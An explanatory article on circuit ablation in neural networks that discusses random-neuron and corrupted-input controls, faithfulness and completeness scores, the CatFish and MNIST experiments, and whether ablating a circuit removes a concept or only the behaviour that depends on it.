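# Testing whether ablating a circuit removes a concept: random-neuron and corrupted-input controls

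## Circuits, ablation and the two directions of a faithfulness test

Circuit ablation tests the claim that a small part of a trained neural network, called a circuit, does a particular job. A researcher switches that part off and checks whether the network can still do the job. In image classifiers, the job is usually recognising a concept, meaning a property that people can name, such as "tabby cat". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

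If the classifier stops recognising tabbies once the part is off, this suggests that the output needed that part, but the network may still hold the concept somewhere else. Researchers use two controls to help interpret such a result: they disable randomly chosen neurons instead, or they replace the part's activity with activity from a picture of something unrelated.

### From a photograph to a circuit

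An image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. In a convolutional network, a neuron is one channel, as in *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025). A channel is a filter that slides across the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The final layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The network converts the logits into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest logit.

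Researchers specify a concept like "tabby" with example images because nobody can write a formula for it. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used 25 images, each showing two tabbies. They had trained their classifier on composite pictures whose classes combine two things, such as tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick, so several output classes included "tabby". The classes that contain the concept are called the target classes, and the rest are called the other classes.

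A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons or connections that a researcher believes is responsible for recognising the concept, and everything outside it is the complement. To find their circuits, Rajaram and colleagues scored each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the size of the earlier neuron's activation by how much the later neuron would change if the earlier one changed slightly. The second factor matters because some neurons respond strongly to tabbies but have little effect on later neurons. The researchers averaged the scores over the example images, kept the *k* best-connected neurons in each layer, and swept back and forth through the layers until the selection stopped changing. The resulting circuit is a hypothesis that ablation can test.

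### Ablation and its replacement values

Ablating neurons means overriding their activations while the network runs. The weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, don't change. The basic procedure has three steps.

1. Run the network on a tabby photograph and record the activations and the logits. This is the clean run.
2. Run it again on the same photograph, and when the computation reaches one of the chosen neurons, put another value in place of its activation.
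3. Let the later layers compute from the altered values, read off the new logits, and compare them with the clean ones over many images.

Rajaram and colleagues refined the ablation for the tabby circuit. They zeroed the circuit's neurons in its first layer, computed the next layer, and then restored that layer's non-circuit neurons to their clean values. Any effect on the output therefore had to travel through the circuit. Without the restoration, non-circuit neurons that take input from the circuit also change, and the measured effect includes their influence on the output.

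Some number has to stand in for the missing activation, so "switching off" a neuron has no single meaning. There are three common choices:

- **Zero.** This is the simplest choice and the one that both Kwon and colleagues and Rajaram and colleagues used in their main experiments.
- **The mean over a dataset.** The neuron stays at its average level whatever the picture shows.
- **The activation from a donor.** The experimenter runs the network on a different image, the donor, and copies that image's activations into the ablated neurons.

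The donor may be a random image from the dataset or an edited copy of the original that lacks the relevant feature. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) classifies ablations by how much information about the original image remains. Zero, the mean and a random donor's activations carry none, so replacing activations with any of them is a *total* ablation. An edited copy shares most of its content with the original, so its activations still carry some of that information and the ablation is only *partial*.

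Copying activations between runs is also called activation patching. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of language models, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe it as three runs: one on the clean input, one on a corrupted input that lacks the relevant signal, and one in which a component's activation is copied from one of those runs into the other. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the network needs the component, and putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

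### Two tests under one name

A whole circuit can also be tested in either direction. A researcher can ablate the complement to test whether the circuit alone can recognise tabbies, or ablate the circuit to test whether the rest of the network still can. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), another paper on language models, calls a circuit *sufficient* if adding it to some minimal remainder of the network produces the behaviour, and *necessary* if ablating it removes the behaviour.

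Researchers have used "faithfulness" for both directions of the test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call a circuit faithful if the behaviour survives when the complement is ablated, and complete if the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated. Kwon and colleagues use the labels the other way round. They ablate the circuit and treat a large fall in the logit as a sign that the circuit faithfully encodes what is in the image, then ablate an equal number of neurons from the complement to assess completeness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses an older and stricter sense of completeness, in which the circuit and the full model must give similar outputs under any knockout.

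The definitions of Arora and colleagues have the advantage of coming with formulas. Choose a measure *m* of the network's behaviour. Arora and colleagues, working on grammatical agreement in a language model, took the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one; Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply the same scheme to image classifiers with the class logit. Write *m*(network) for the value in the intact network, *m*(circuit) for the value with the complement ablated, *m*(complement) for the value with the circuit ablated, and *m*(nothing) for the value with everything ablated. Then:

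Faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(network) − *m*(nothing)]

Completeness = [*m*(complement) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(network) − *m*(nothing)]

Over a dataset, one averages the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. A *low* completeness score is better because it means that little of the behaviour is left once the circuit is ablated.

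A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer before the output has three neurons, for stripes, pointed ears and sofas, and that

tabby logit = 3 × stripes + 2 × ears + 1 × sofa.

A photograph of a tabby on a sofa gives activations of 3, 2 and 2, so the logit is 9 + 4 + 2 = 15. Over the whole dataset the three neurons average 1, 0.5 and 1, so setting all of them to their means gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The claimed circuit consists of the stripe and ear neurons. Ablating the sofa neuron leaves 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so faithfulness is (14 − 5) / (15 − 5) = 0.9. Ablating the circuit leaves 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so completeness is (6 − 5) / (15 − 5) = 0.1. This is a good circuit, though the sofa neuron also contributes a little to the logit.

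The two scores add up to 1 here, as they must whenever the output is a plain sum of the neurons' contributions. One test would be enough in that case, but real networks are not plain sums.

In a network whose tabby logit is 4 times the larger of the stripe and ear activations, let both activations be 3, both means be 0.5, and the circuit be the stripe neuron alone. The logit is 12 when the network is intact and 2 when both neurons are ablated to their means. Ablating only the ear neuron leaves the logit at 12, so faithfulness is a perfect 1. Ablating only the stripe neuron also leaves it at 12, because the ear activation is still 3, so completeness is 1, the worst value for a claim that the network needs the circuit. If the logit is instead 4 times the smaller activation, ablating either neuron lowers it to 2 and both scores are 0, because the stripe neuron is necessary for the intact logit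 but not sufficient.

Something like this gap appears in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026). Ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced "faithfulness" (here, what is left after damage to the circuit) to below 0.1 in all four language models tested, although the circuits that could do the task on their own were often large and spread out. Ablating a set of connections can therefore break a behaviour even when the set is far too small to produce it.

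### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

Claims that a concept has been removed rest on ablating its circuit. If a classifier labels 90% of tabby photographs correctly before the tabby circuit is ablated and 20% afterwards, that drop alone is hard to interpret, for two reasons.

Damage of any kind may lower accuracy. Kwon and colleagues measured the average logit over 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, in several classifiers. In ResNet101, a deep convolutional network, the average fell from 17.46 to 6.18 when they zeroed the circuits, and to 13.80 when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. The drop from zeroing random neurons was almost a third as large as the drop from zeroing the circuits. In the smaller ResNet50, the average fell from 17.17 to 6.41 with the circuits zeroed and to 15.66 with random neurons zeroed, so the random drop was only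 about a seventh as large.

Random ablation does not always reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues worked with vision transformers, a different family of image classifiers, and ablated learned features instead of single neurons. Ablating the ten most important upstream features for a class cut CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22, while ablating random ones raised it to 0.66. In a second model, DINO, random ablation lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.76 to 0.73. Apparently one cannot predict the effect of random ablation and has to measure it in each network.

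The other reason is that the replacement value may itself hurt performance. Li and Janson distinguish two ways this can happen when an activation is overridden. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the original activation carried, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information. The new value may make the later layers process the image as though it were a different one, or it may combine with the untouched neurons' values in a way that no training image produced. A tabby photograph with its stripe neurons at zero and its fur, ear and whisker neurons at full strength could be such a combination. If so, a wrong answer may be due more to the unfamiliar combination than to the absence of "tabby".

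Using real activations can still produce combinations that do not occur on natural inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometrical proof. Suppose that the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius *r* for images of one class. One image lies at the right-hand edge of the disc and another at the top. Combining the first neuron's value from the first image with the second neuron's value from the second image gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc, though both values came from genuine images of the class. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the later layers do not respond to it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are dormant on natural inputs. It is unsettled how often pernicious departures occur. *Right Answer,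 Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a dispute over whether one form of patching commonly succeeds through a dormant pathway.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a work on language models, argues that pushing activations away from plausible values should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is reassuring for a test that ablates the circuit's complement, because the implausible values make the task harder, so success is stronger evidence for the circuit. But the same tendency biases a test that ablates the circuit itself, because any harm the implausible values cause is counted as evidence that the circuit mattered.

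The random-neuron control tests whether accuracy falls only because ablation damages the network in general. The experimenter picks a random set with as many neurons in each layer as the circuit, ablates it in the same way, and compares the two drops in accuracy. If ablating random sets leaves tabby recognition nearly intact but ablating the circuit destroys it, the number of neurons ablated cannot explain the difference, so the choice of neurons must matter. Rajaram and colleagues ran this comparison for their concept circuits. A stricter version also matches activation strength, because zeroing neurons that are already near zero changes almost nothing, and a random set of such neurons would be too weak a comparison. Chen and colleagues did something similar in one experiment by drawing their random features from the highly active ones.

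The corrupted-input control addresses the concern that artificial replacement values, rather than the loss of the concept, cause the result. The experimenter runs the network on an input that lacks the concept, either an edited version of the original or an image of another class, and copies the resulting activations into the circuit. In a separate experiment on a circuit for cars, Rajaram and colleagues copied activations from a randomly chosen banana photograph while the network processed images of sports cars. Each copied value is one that the neuron takes on a natural photograph, so an artificial zero cannot explain the result, and the banana photograph contains no car for the circuit to detect. However, the banana photograph also introduces its own content, because the later layers receive part of its activation pattern along with the rest of the car's.

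## The case that a controlled ablation shows a concept has been removed

A claim that an ablation removed a concept needs a definition of removal. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives one, called "concept erasure", which ties each concept to a particular failure. In the paper's example, a model that has lost the concept "dog" would caption pictures of dogs inaccurately. An ablation succeeds if it produces that failure and leaves the rest of the model's behavior unchanged.

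Their formal version treats the ablation as a switch with two positions. Write *x* for the input, *Z* for the switch and *A* for the failure. *A* is a function that gives a degraded output for every input involving the concept and is undefined for all other inputs. Then:

output = *A*(*x*), if *Z* = 1 and *A* is defined for *x*

output = the intact model's output for *x*, otherwise

The ablation has erased the concept if overriding the chosen neurons always has exactly the same effect on the output as setting *Z* to 1. An ablation meant to erase the concept "tabby" would fail this standard if it changed the label of even one teapot.

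Real ablations fall noticeably short of the standard, so researchers measure how close they come. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, split the criterion into efficacy (the model now does badly on the targeted behaviour) and specificity (it does as well as before on everything unrelated). Their results for GPT-2, a small language model, show why both are needed. Training the model to do badly on toxic text cut the average toxicity of its output from 0.453 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also raised the model's loss on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 4.264 to 15.287, leaving the model unusable. Ablating 12 of the network's 11,611 connections lowered toxicity only to 0.328 but barely raised the loss, to 4.280.

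*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), also on language models, combines the two halves into one score, which is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. If tabby accuracy falls by 70 points and accuracy on the other concepts falls by an average of 5, the score is 65. The paper's ideal erased model must give a different label where it used to give the target one, but it can be any other label. The function *A* can be stricter, because the researcher can specify which wrong outputs count.

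A classifier only scores the classes for each image. Suppose that after the ablation it scores a tabby photograph as we would expect if it couldn't recognise tabbies, its scores for other photographs haven't changed, and ablating the same number of other neurons has no such effect. The classifier then behaves like one without the concept, and anyone who claims the concept is still there has to explain what difference it makes.

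### A classifier with known ingredients

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of this argument because nobody knows which intermediate concepts a network uses to label them. Rajaram and colleagues, who first presented their work at a 2023 workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, avoided this problem by building a dataset, CatFish, from concepts they chose themselves. It combines ten ImageNet classes: tabby, tench (a fish), sports car, hotpot, shopping cart, petri dish, pajama, loafer, joystick and guillotine.

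The researchers used 20 of the 45 possible pairs of ten concepts as output classes. According to a poster by Rajaram and colleagues, "tabby" occurs in four classes (paired with petri dish, pajama, joystick and hotpot) and "loafer" in five.

To make an image, they took one photograph of each of the two concepts, shrank both to 100 by 100 pixels, and placed them without overlap on a plain background of 300 by 300 pixels. They made 3,000 training images per class, or 60,000 in all, and used different photographs for the test images. They then fine-tuned InceptionV1, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on the 20 composite classes.

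The task never requires the network to classify a tabby on its own, but an obvious way to do the task is to recognise the two halves separately and combine them, since ten detectors would then cover all 20 classes. If the network does this, each concept should have a circuit that several classes share. To find the circuit for "tabby", the researchers used their 25 double-tabby pictures. Tabby-tabby isn't one of the 20 classes, so these pictures present the concept without a partner.

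### From attribution scores to a circuit

The pairwise scores behind the tabby circuit come from a method called Cross-Layer Attribution. For a neuron *m* and a neuron *n* in the next layer, the score on one image is:

score(*m*, *n*) = |*a*| × ∂‖*n*‖ / ∂*a*

Here *a* is the activation of *m*, and ‖*n*‖ is the overall strength of *n*'s output. (A channel produces a map of values, so its strength is the square root of the sum of their squares.) The derivative is the rate at which ‖*n*‖ grows with *a*. When *a* is positive, multiplying it by the derivative roughly estimates how much of *n*'s output would disappear if *m* went to zero. The score therefore predicts, with little computation, how ablating *m* will affect the next layer.

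Both the activation and the derivative matter. In an invented example, three neurons feed the same later neuron. Neuron A has an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.1, B has 4 and 0.8, and C has 0.5 and 2. Multiplying the two gives scores of 1, 3.2 and 1. A researcher who looked only at activation would pick A, and one who looked only at the derivative would pick C, although B contributes about three times as much as either.

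Rajaram and colleagues began the sweeps through the layers with the *k* first-layer neurons that had the highest total score towards all neurons in the next layer. When sweeping forward, they chose the *k* neurons in each layer with the highest total score from the circuit neurons in the previous layer. When sweeping backward, they chose the *k* neurons with the highest total score towards the circuit neurons in the following layer.

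The scores measure only how one internal layer affects the next and don't use the output classes, so the fall in tabby-pajama accuracy is a real finding. If the procedure had picked neurons for their effect on the tabby-pajama logit, the selection would have partly guaranteed that fall.

The derivative keeps its sign, though, so a neuron that mostly suppresses neurons in the next layer gets a negative score and will usually stay out of the circuit. The method therefore finds the part of the network that adds up evidence for a tabby, and may miss any neurons that help the network rule tabbies out.

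The researchers had some independent reason to trust the neurons that Cross-Layer Attribution selected. Chris Olah and colleagues had earlier traced a car circuit by hand in the ordinary InceptionV1. It consists of a car neuron and three neurons in the previous layer, for wheels, windows and car bodies. When run on 100 photographs of cars and limited to five neurons per layer, Cross-Layer Attribution found all four, along with other neurons that respond to cars.

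The circuits also didn't depend much on the choice of *k*. When the researchers recomputed a circuit from scratch at successive sizes, consecutive circuits shared at least 85% of the neurons that appeared in either one.

### Edge pruning

Rajaram and colleagues use the term "edge pruning" for their ablation of the tabby circuit, which includes restoring clean values. It cuts the connections between the circuit's first and second layers. To illustrate, suppose the first layer of a toy network has a stripe neuron with an activation of 3, which belongs to the tabby circuit, and a texture neuron with an activation of 1, which doesn't. In the second layer, a tabby-face neuron inside the circuit computes 2 × stripe + texture, and a fabric neuron outside it computes stripe + 3 × texture.

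1. Run the network normally and store the activations of both layers. The tabby-face neuron is at 7 and the fabric neuron at 6.
2. Run it again on the same image and set the stripe neuron to 0.
3. Compute the second layer from the altered values. The tabby-face neuron falls to 1 and the fabric neuron to 3.
4. Put the fabric neuron back to its stored value of 6, leave the tabby-face neuron at 1, and let the rest of the network run on to the class scores.

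This effectively cuts only the connection from the stripe neuron to the tabby-face neuron. The fabric neuron's restored value of 6 still includes the 3 that came from the stripe neuron. Edge pruning therefore causes little disruption, because second-layer neurons outside the circuit keep their normal values, including any information about the tabby that reached them. If the classifier fails on tabbies anyway, widespread disruption is unlikely to be the cause.

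### Four ways of choosing the neurons

Rajaram and colleagues pruned each circuit at many sizes and compared it with three other sets of *k* neurons per layer: random neurons, the neurons with the largest weights (following the approach Olah and colleagues had used by hand), and the neurons with the strongest activations on the example images.

Pruning random neurons or neurons with large weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. Pruning strongly activated neurons significantly lowered accuracy on the target classes, and pruning the attributed circuit lowered it much more.

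Ablating random sets of neurons rules out the number of neurons removed as the explanation, at least if random sets are a demanding enough comparison. Ablating strongly activated neurons is a better control because those neurons respond to tabbies. They overlapped little with the attributed circuit, and ablating them did less damage, so the circuit's effect can't be explained just by its neurons responding to tabbies.

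Ablating either the attributed circuits or the strongly activated neurons slightly raised accuracy on the other classes. The researchers attribute the rise to fewer false alarms. Before the ablation, the network sometimes labelled an image without a tabby as one of the tabby classes, and afterwards it could not easily make that mistake. On the score that Fereidouni and colleagues use, the rise would count as a negative drop, so the result would be better than the fall on the target classes alone.

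The probability of the correct class also declined gradually as the researchers pruned larger and larger tabby circuits. A gradual decline would be expected if the neurons carried the concept jointly, and it counts against the idea that pruning had merely broken a single fragile unit.

They also applied Cross-Layer Attribution to whole classes, such as tabby-pajama. The circuit for a class overlapped heavily with the combined tabby and pajama circuits, and the tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick circuits shared five neurons. This supports the idea that the classes' circuits share parts. If each class had its own separate detector, "removing tabby" would only mean damaging four unrelated detectors at once.

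Even perfect removal should not reduce accuracy on the target classes to zero. A network that recognises a petri dish but cannot identify the object next to it still has only two classes to choose from, tabby-petridish and petridish-loafer, so a random choice between them would be right half the time. The chance of being right is one in four for tabby-hotpot and one in five for tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick. Perfect removal combined with random choice would therefore leave average accuracy across the four tabby classes at about 29%.

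### Where the lost probability went

The best evidence in the experiment comes from the wrong answers. A classifier can lose accuracy in many ways, and a single percentage looks much the same for all of them. Its probabilities over the 20 classes contain far more information. Take a picture of a sports car and a loafer. Different kinds of damage should leave different patterns:

| What the ablation did | Where the probability should go |
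|---|---|
| Damaged the network in general | Over all 20 classes, about 5% each, or on to some arbitrary favourite |
| Broke a detector for the whole class sportscar-loafer | To other sports car classes as well as other loafer classes |
| Removed "sports car" and nothing else | To the five loafer classes, about 20% each |

When Rajaram and colleagues pruned the sports car circuit, the network gave roughly equal probability to every class containing a loafer, including sportscar-loafer, pajama-loafer and shoppingcart-loafer. This is the pattern in the last row, and they report it as the general result for their concepts.

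This pattern addresses several objections that the fall in accuracy doesn't. The network still recognised the loafer, so its later layers were working. It no longer favoured the sports car classes, so the ablation affected more than one output. It also rated sports cars no higher than pajamas or shopping carts, which weren't in the picture, so the ablation had reduced the evidence for a sports car to about the level of the evidence for absent objects.

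The even split is also evidence against spoofing, Li and Janson's term for the false information that a replacement value may insert. If zeroing the sports car neurons had made the activations resemble those for a pajama, most of the probability should have gone to pajama-loafer. The nearly even split suggests that the zeros didn't push the model towards any particular substitute. This rules out the most obvious kind of distortion, though not every kind.

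In Geiger and colleagues' terms, CatFish makes it possible to write down the function *A*. For an image of a sports car and a loafer, the degraded output is an even spread over the loafer classes. Few concepts allow such a precise statement. For an ordinary ImageNet photograph of a tabby, it's unclear what a classifier without "tabby" *should* predict, perhaps Egyptian cat, tiger, or the sofa underneath. Without a definite expectation, one can only test whether the label changed, which is weaker evidence.

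### An ablation that improves accuracy

In a second experiment by Rajaram and colleagues, general damage is an even less likely explanation because the ablation improved the model. CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, is easily misled by writing in a picture. It may label an apple as an iPod if the word "iPod" is taped to it. The researchers had CLIP label traffic lights as red or green when text in the image named the opposite colour, and it got 3% right.

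They then used Cross-Layer Attribution to find the circuit that detects text. They ablated it by setting all its neurons to zero in every layer and holding all other neurons at their normal values. With 6% of the connections in one layer pruned, accuracy on the misleading images rose to 87%.

There are two possible answers, so a model too damaged to use either the text or the lamp would get about 50%. A model that reaches 87% must be much less influenced by the text than before and still able to tell red lamps from green ones. The researchers tried three layers and a range of circuit widths, and the choice of layer mattered, so 87% is what the method achieved at a favourable setting. Even so, it's hard to see how indiscriminate damage could produce such a figure at any setting.

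### Limits of the CatFish design

CatFish was an easy test for the removal view. InceptionV1 had already learned tabbies and sports cars as separate classes, and training on the composite labels then rewarded it for keeping them apart and recombining them. The two halves of each image never overlap, and the plain background removes the surroundings in which tabbies and sports cars usually appear. A concept such as "striped" or "old" has no label of its own, and a network may never have formed a separable part for it.

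Kwon and colleagues make a related criticism. The method yields a single circuit for each set of examples, and they say it is limited to relationships relevant to the classes. Their own method found 17 circuits for one photograph of a scoreboard, including circuits for the sky behind it, flags and a clock. The CatFish poster itself lists two further restrictions: the method needs a well-defined set of example images, and it requires every circuit to have the same shape, with a fixed number of neurons per layer.

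Rajaram and colleagues also show the CatFish results in plots and describe them in words such as "negligible" and "roughly equal", but they don't give accuracies for each concept and circuit size. A reader therefore can't calculate how far the circuit's effect exceeds that of the strongly activated neurons, or check how even the split is. For the same reason, the comparison with the 29% that perfect removal would leave for tabbies can only be approximate.

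The most important limit is in step 4 of edge pruning, where the restored values come from a run in which the circuit was intact. Edge pruning blocks one path while a particular image passes through the network, and it needs a second, undamaged copy of the computation. It doesn't produce an edited classifier that someone could save and use. If a researcher permanently zeroed the same neurons, neurons outside the circuit would change too, and both the effect on the target classes and the damage to the other classes could be larger. The researchers claim only that pruning removes the concept "from the output distribution". They add that the network should fail to represent the concept *if* the circuit is exhaustive. The test doesn't show whether the concept survives elsewhere in the network.

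### Removing a digit from a small network

Li and colleagues give exact figures and edit their model permanently, neither of which CatFish does. They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and set out to remove its ability to recognise the digit 3.

A trivial way to do this is to cut the connections into the output neuron for 3. The network would then never answer "3", but it might still recognise threes just as well up to the last step. To block this shortcut, Li and colleagues merged the digits into pairs, so that the network had five outputs instead of ten. If 3 shares an output with 7, for example, that output has to keep working for sevens, so the ablation must separate the two digits somewhere before the output. The merged labels serve the same purpose as the composite classes in CatFish, since in both cases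 no output belongs to the target concept alone.

They chose the connections to ablate by training a mask. Each connection gets a number *w* between 0 and 1, and it passes on:

*w* × (its real value) + (1 − *w*) × (a replacement value)

All the numbers start at 1, which leaves the network intact. Training then adjusts them to keep the network accurate on the ordinary training data, make it fail on 30 example threes, and ablate as little as possible. The penalty for ablation is the sum of √(1 − *w*) over all connections, where *w* is a connection's number. Half-ablating two connections adds 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41, to the penalty, while ablating one completely adds 1, so the penalty pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1. After training, the researchers rounded every number to 0 or 1.

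The resulting mask ablated 400 of about 38,000 connections, roughly 1%. On threes held out of the training, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five outputs. On the other digits, accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%. Unlike edge pruning, the method restores nothing from a clean run, so these accuracies are for a network that lacks the 400 connections.

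Li and colleagues call this "a modest success", which seems fair. Their measured result meets both halves of the criterion, and the failure generalised from 30 examples to unseen threes. But the mask was trained to make the network fail on threes, so the failure is less surprising than it was for the CatFish circuits, which the researchers selected without reference to the output. Ablating 400 random connections would show how much of the failure is due to the number ablated, though the network's 97% score on other digits already makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

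The 21% figure can also be explained in more than one way. The network may be answering more or less at random when shown a three, as it would if the relevant information no longer reached the output. Or it may still label a fifth of the threes correctly and consistently give the rest the same wrong label, which would require the later part of the network to still distinguish threes from other digits. A breakdown of the wrong answers, like the one for the loafer classes in CatFish, would help distinguish between these explanations.

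Li and colleagues describe their aim as breaking behaviours "as opposed to erasing information", and contrast their approach with earlier work on removing information from a model's internal representation.

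## The case that ablation shows dependence on a circuit and no more

Li and colleagues' distinction between breaking a behaviour and erasing information matters here because a claim that a concept has been removed can mean three different things:

1. Behavioural removal: the network's output no longer reflects the concept.
2. Representational removal: nobody can decode the concept from the network's activations any more.
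3. Durable removal: the concept doesn't come back when someone briefly retrains the network.

An ablation test measures only behavioural removal, which the experimenter reads off the network's output. Testing for representational removal means examining the activations that remain, usually with a linear probe. This is a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's activations to predict whether the concept is present. Testing for durable removal means retraining the network and seeing how quickly the concept returns.

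Critics argue that a concept still inside the network matters even if it no longer affects the output, a point that defenders of the removal view may question. Anyone with the network's weights can read its activations, retrain it, or build a new classifier on its features. If the concept is still there, all of these will work better than they would on a network that had never learned it.

### Two copies of one concept

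A toy network shows how the three claims come apart. Suppose that half of a set of photographs show a tabby, and that one layer of the network has two neurons, A and B. Each is at 1 when there is a tabby in the picture and at 0 when there isn't. The network answers "tabby" whenever this score is above zero:

tabby score = 4 × A + 0 × B − 2

The intact network scores 2 on tabbies and −2 on everything else, so it is always right. B carries the same information as A but has no effect on the output. Zeroing A brings the score to −2 for every photograph, so the network never answers "tabby" and is right half the time, which is chance.

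This result would pass both usual controls. Zeroing an unrelated neuron has no effect on the score, and copying A's activation from a photograph of a banana has the same effect as zeroing A, because A is 0 for bananas. But a probe that reads B still identifies every tabby.

The concept also comes back quickly. Suppose someone retrains only B's weight and the constant, using equal numbers of tabbies and other photographs, logistic loss and a step size of 1. After three steps of gradient descent, the score is 0.02 for tabbies and −1.11 for everything else, so the network again classifies every photograph correctly. A network without B would first have to learn a new tabby detector.

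Now suppose the output uses whichever copy is larger:

tabby score = 4 × max(A, B) − 2

As in the earlier example with stripes and ears, zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing. A researcher who ablated them one at a time might conclude that neither has anything to do with tabbies. Zeroing both reduces accuracy to chance, and if the layer holds no other information about tabbies, a probe on that layer also fails.

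Even then, a probe might succeed on the earlier layers from which A and B were computed, since the ablation didn't touch them. A powerful enough probe could even find the tabby in the pixels of the photograph. Anyone claiming representational removal therefore has to specify the layer, the kind of probe, and how well that kind of probe would do on a network that never learned the concept.

### Why some methods find only one branch

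The two toy networks differ in how the output combines its inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* generalizes this difference into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving node needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

The paper includes a small model that implements all three. Two components, A₁ and A₂, feed a single node, which adds them up to get *x* and then applies a formula. ReLU(*x*) means *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both components output 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The node's output is as follows:

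| Gate | Formula | Intact | A₁ ablated | A₂ ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(*x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(*x*) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Most methods for finding circuits start from a clean run and look for connections whose loss changes the output. The OR row shows the trouble with this. Three common types of method go wrong on it in slightly different ways:

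- A greedy search cuts one connection at a time. It cuts A₁, sees no change, and discards it for good. When it then cuts A₂, the output collapses, so it keeps A₂. Had it started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead.
- A linear estimate predicts the effect of each cut from derivatives in the intact network. With both inputs on, *x* is 2 and the OR formula is flat, so both derivatives are zero and the method finds neither branch.
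- A trained mask looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output. It needs one branch for that, and the penalty on size gets rid of the other. Which branch survives depends on the mask's starting values.

Cross-Layer Attribution, which Rajaram and colleagues used to find the tabby circuit, also relies on derivatives in the intact network, so it could miss the same effects as the linear estimate.

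Starting instead from a corrupted run, with both inputs off, solves the OR problem. Restoring either input switches the OR gate on, so the search finds both branches. But restoring only one input of an AND gate does nothing, so this search misses AND gates. The paper's remedy is to run both searches and combine them.

A circuit can therefore pass a test of faithfulness or completeness and still leave out part of the mechanism. The smallest circuit that fully reproduces a behaviour needs only one branch of each OR gate, so ablating it may do very little because a backup remains outside it. The smallest circuit whose ablation does the most damage needs only one input of each AND gate. If a network recognises a tabby by stripes AND ears, cutting the stripe input removes the tabby output completely, although the ear detector still works and would help anyone trying to rebuild the concept.

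The paper tested these predictions in GPT-2, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Cutting one connection into a supposed OR gate had little effect on the output. For AND gates, cutting one connection did about as much harm as cutting two, while for ADDER gates, cutting two did clearly more harm than cutting one. Across three tasks and circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, ablating circuits from the combined search hurt performance more than ablating equally large circuits from the ordinary search. The gap was widest for the linear estimate, as expected, since that method misses both branches.

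Nearly all the OR gates in the greedy-search circuit for that sentence task joined components with the same function, so they look like backups. But ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output, so backups don't produce most of the behaviour, at least in this model. Experiments on GPT-2 can't show how common backups are in image classifiers.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

If discovery methods choose arbitrarily among interchangeable connections, running the same method twice should give two different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this on a large scale in language models. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, then has to produce the target. They ran a greedy search on five models of increasing size. For each model, they used three independent samples from each of five word sets,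 four ranging from rare to common words and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits.

In the smallest model, two circuits from the same set of words shared about 80% of the connections found in either one, but in the largest they shared only 38%. Yet ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases, and in the other six the model got at most one example in 225 right.

In the largest model, two circuits can share well under half their connections and both pass the ablation test perfectly, so neither can be the sole copying mechanism. The circuits probably share a core. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appear in the circuits for most word sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy on their own, so ablating any one circuit removes most of what the others rely on. The test shows that the behaviour depends on something in the circuit, but not that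 every part of the circuit matters or that the circuit contains everything relevant.

In this experiment, the model still represents the answer even when ablation reduces its accuracy to 0%. The researchers took the replacement values from a prompt that differed only in its last five words. Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the activations at the target word's position did not change. The answer was still in the model, at the sixth position, but no longer reached the output. Because of this design, the ablation could remove the behaviour but not the representation.

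Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe earlier work on the "Hydra effect", in which ablating an important part of a language model leads backup parts to contribute more. A backup may do little in the intact model and become important only after the ablation, so looking for the neurons that matter most in normal operation may miss it.

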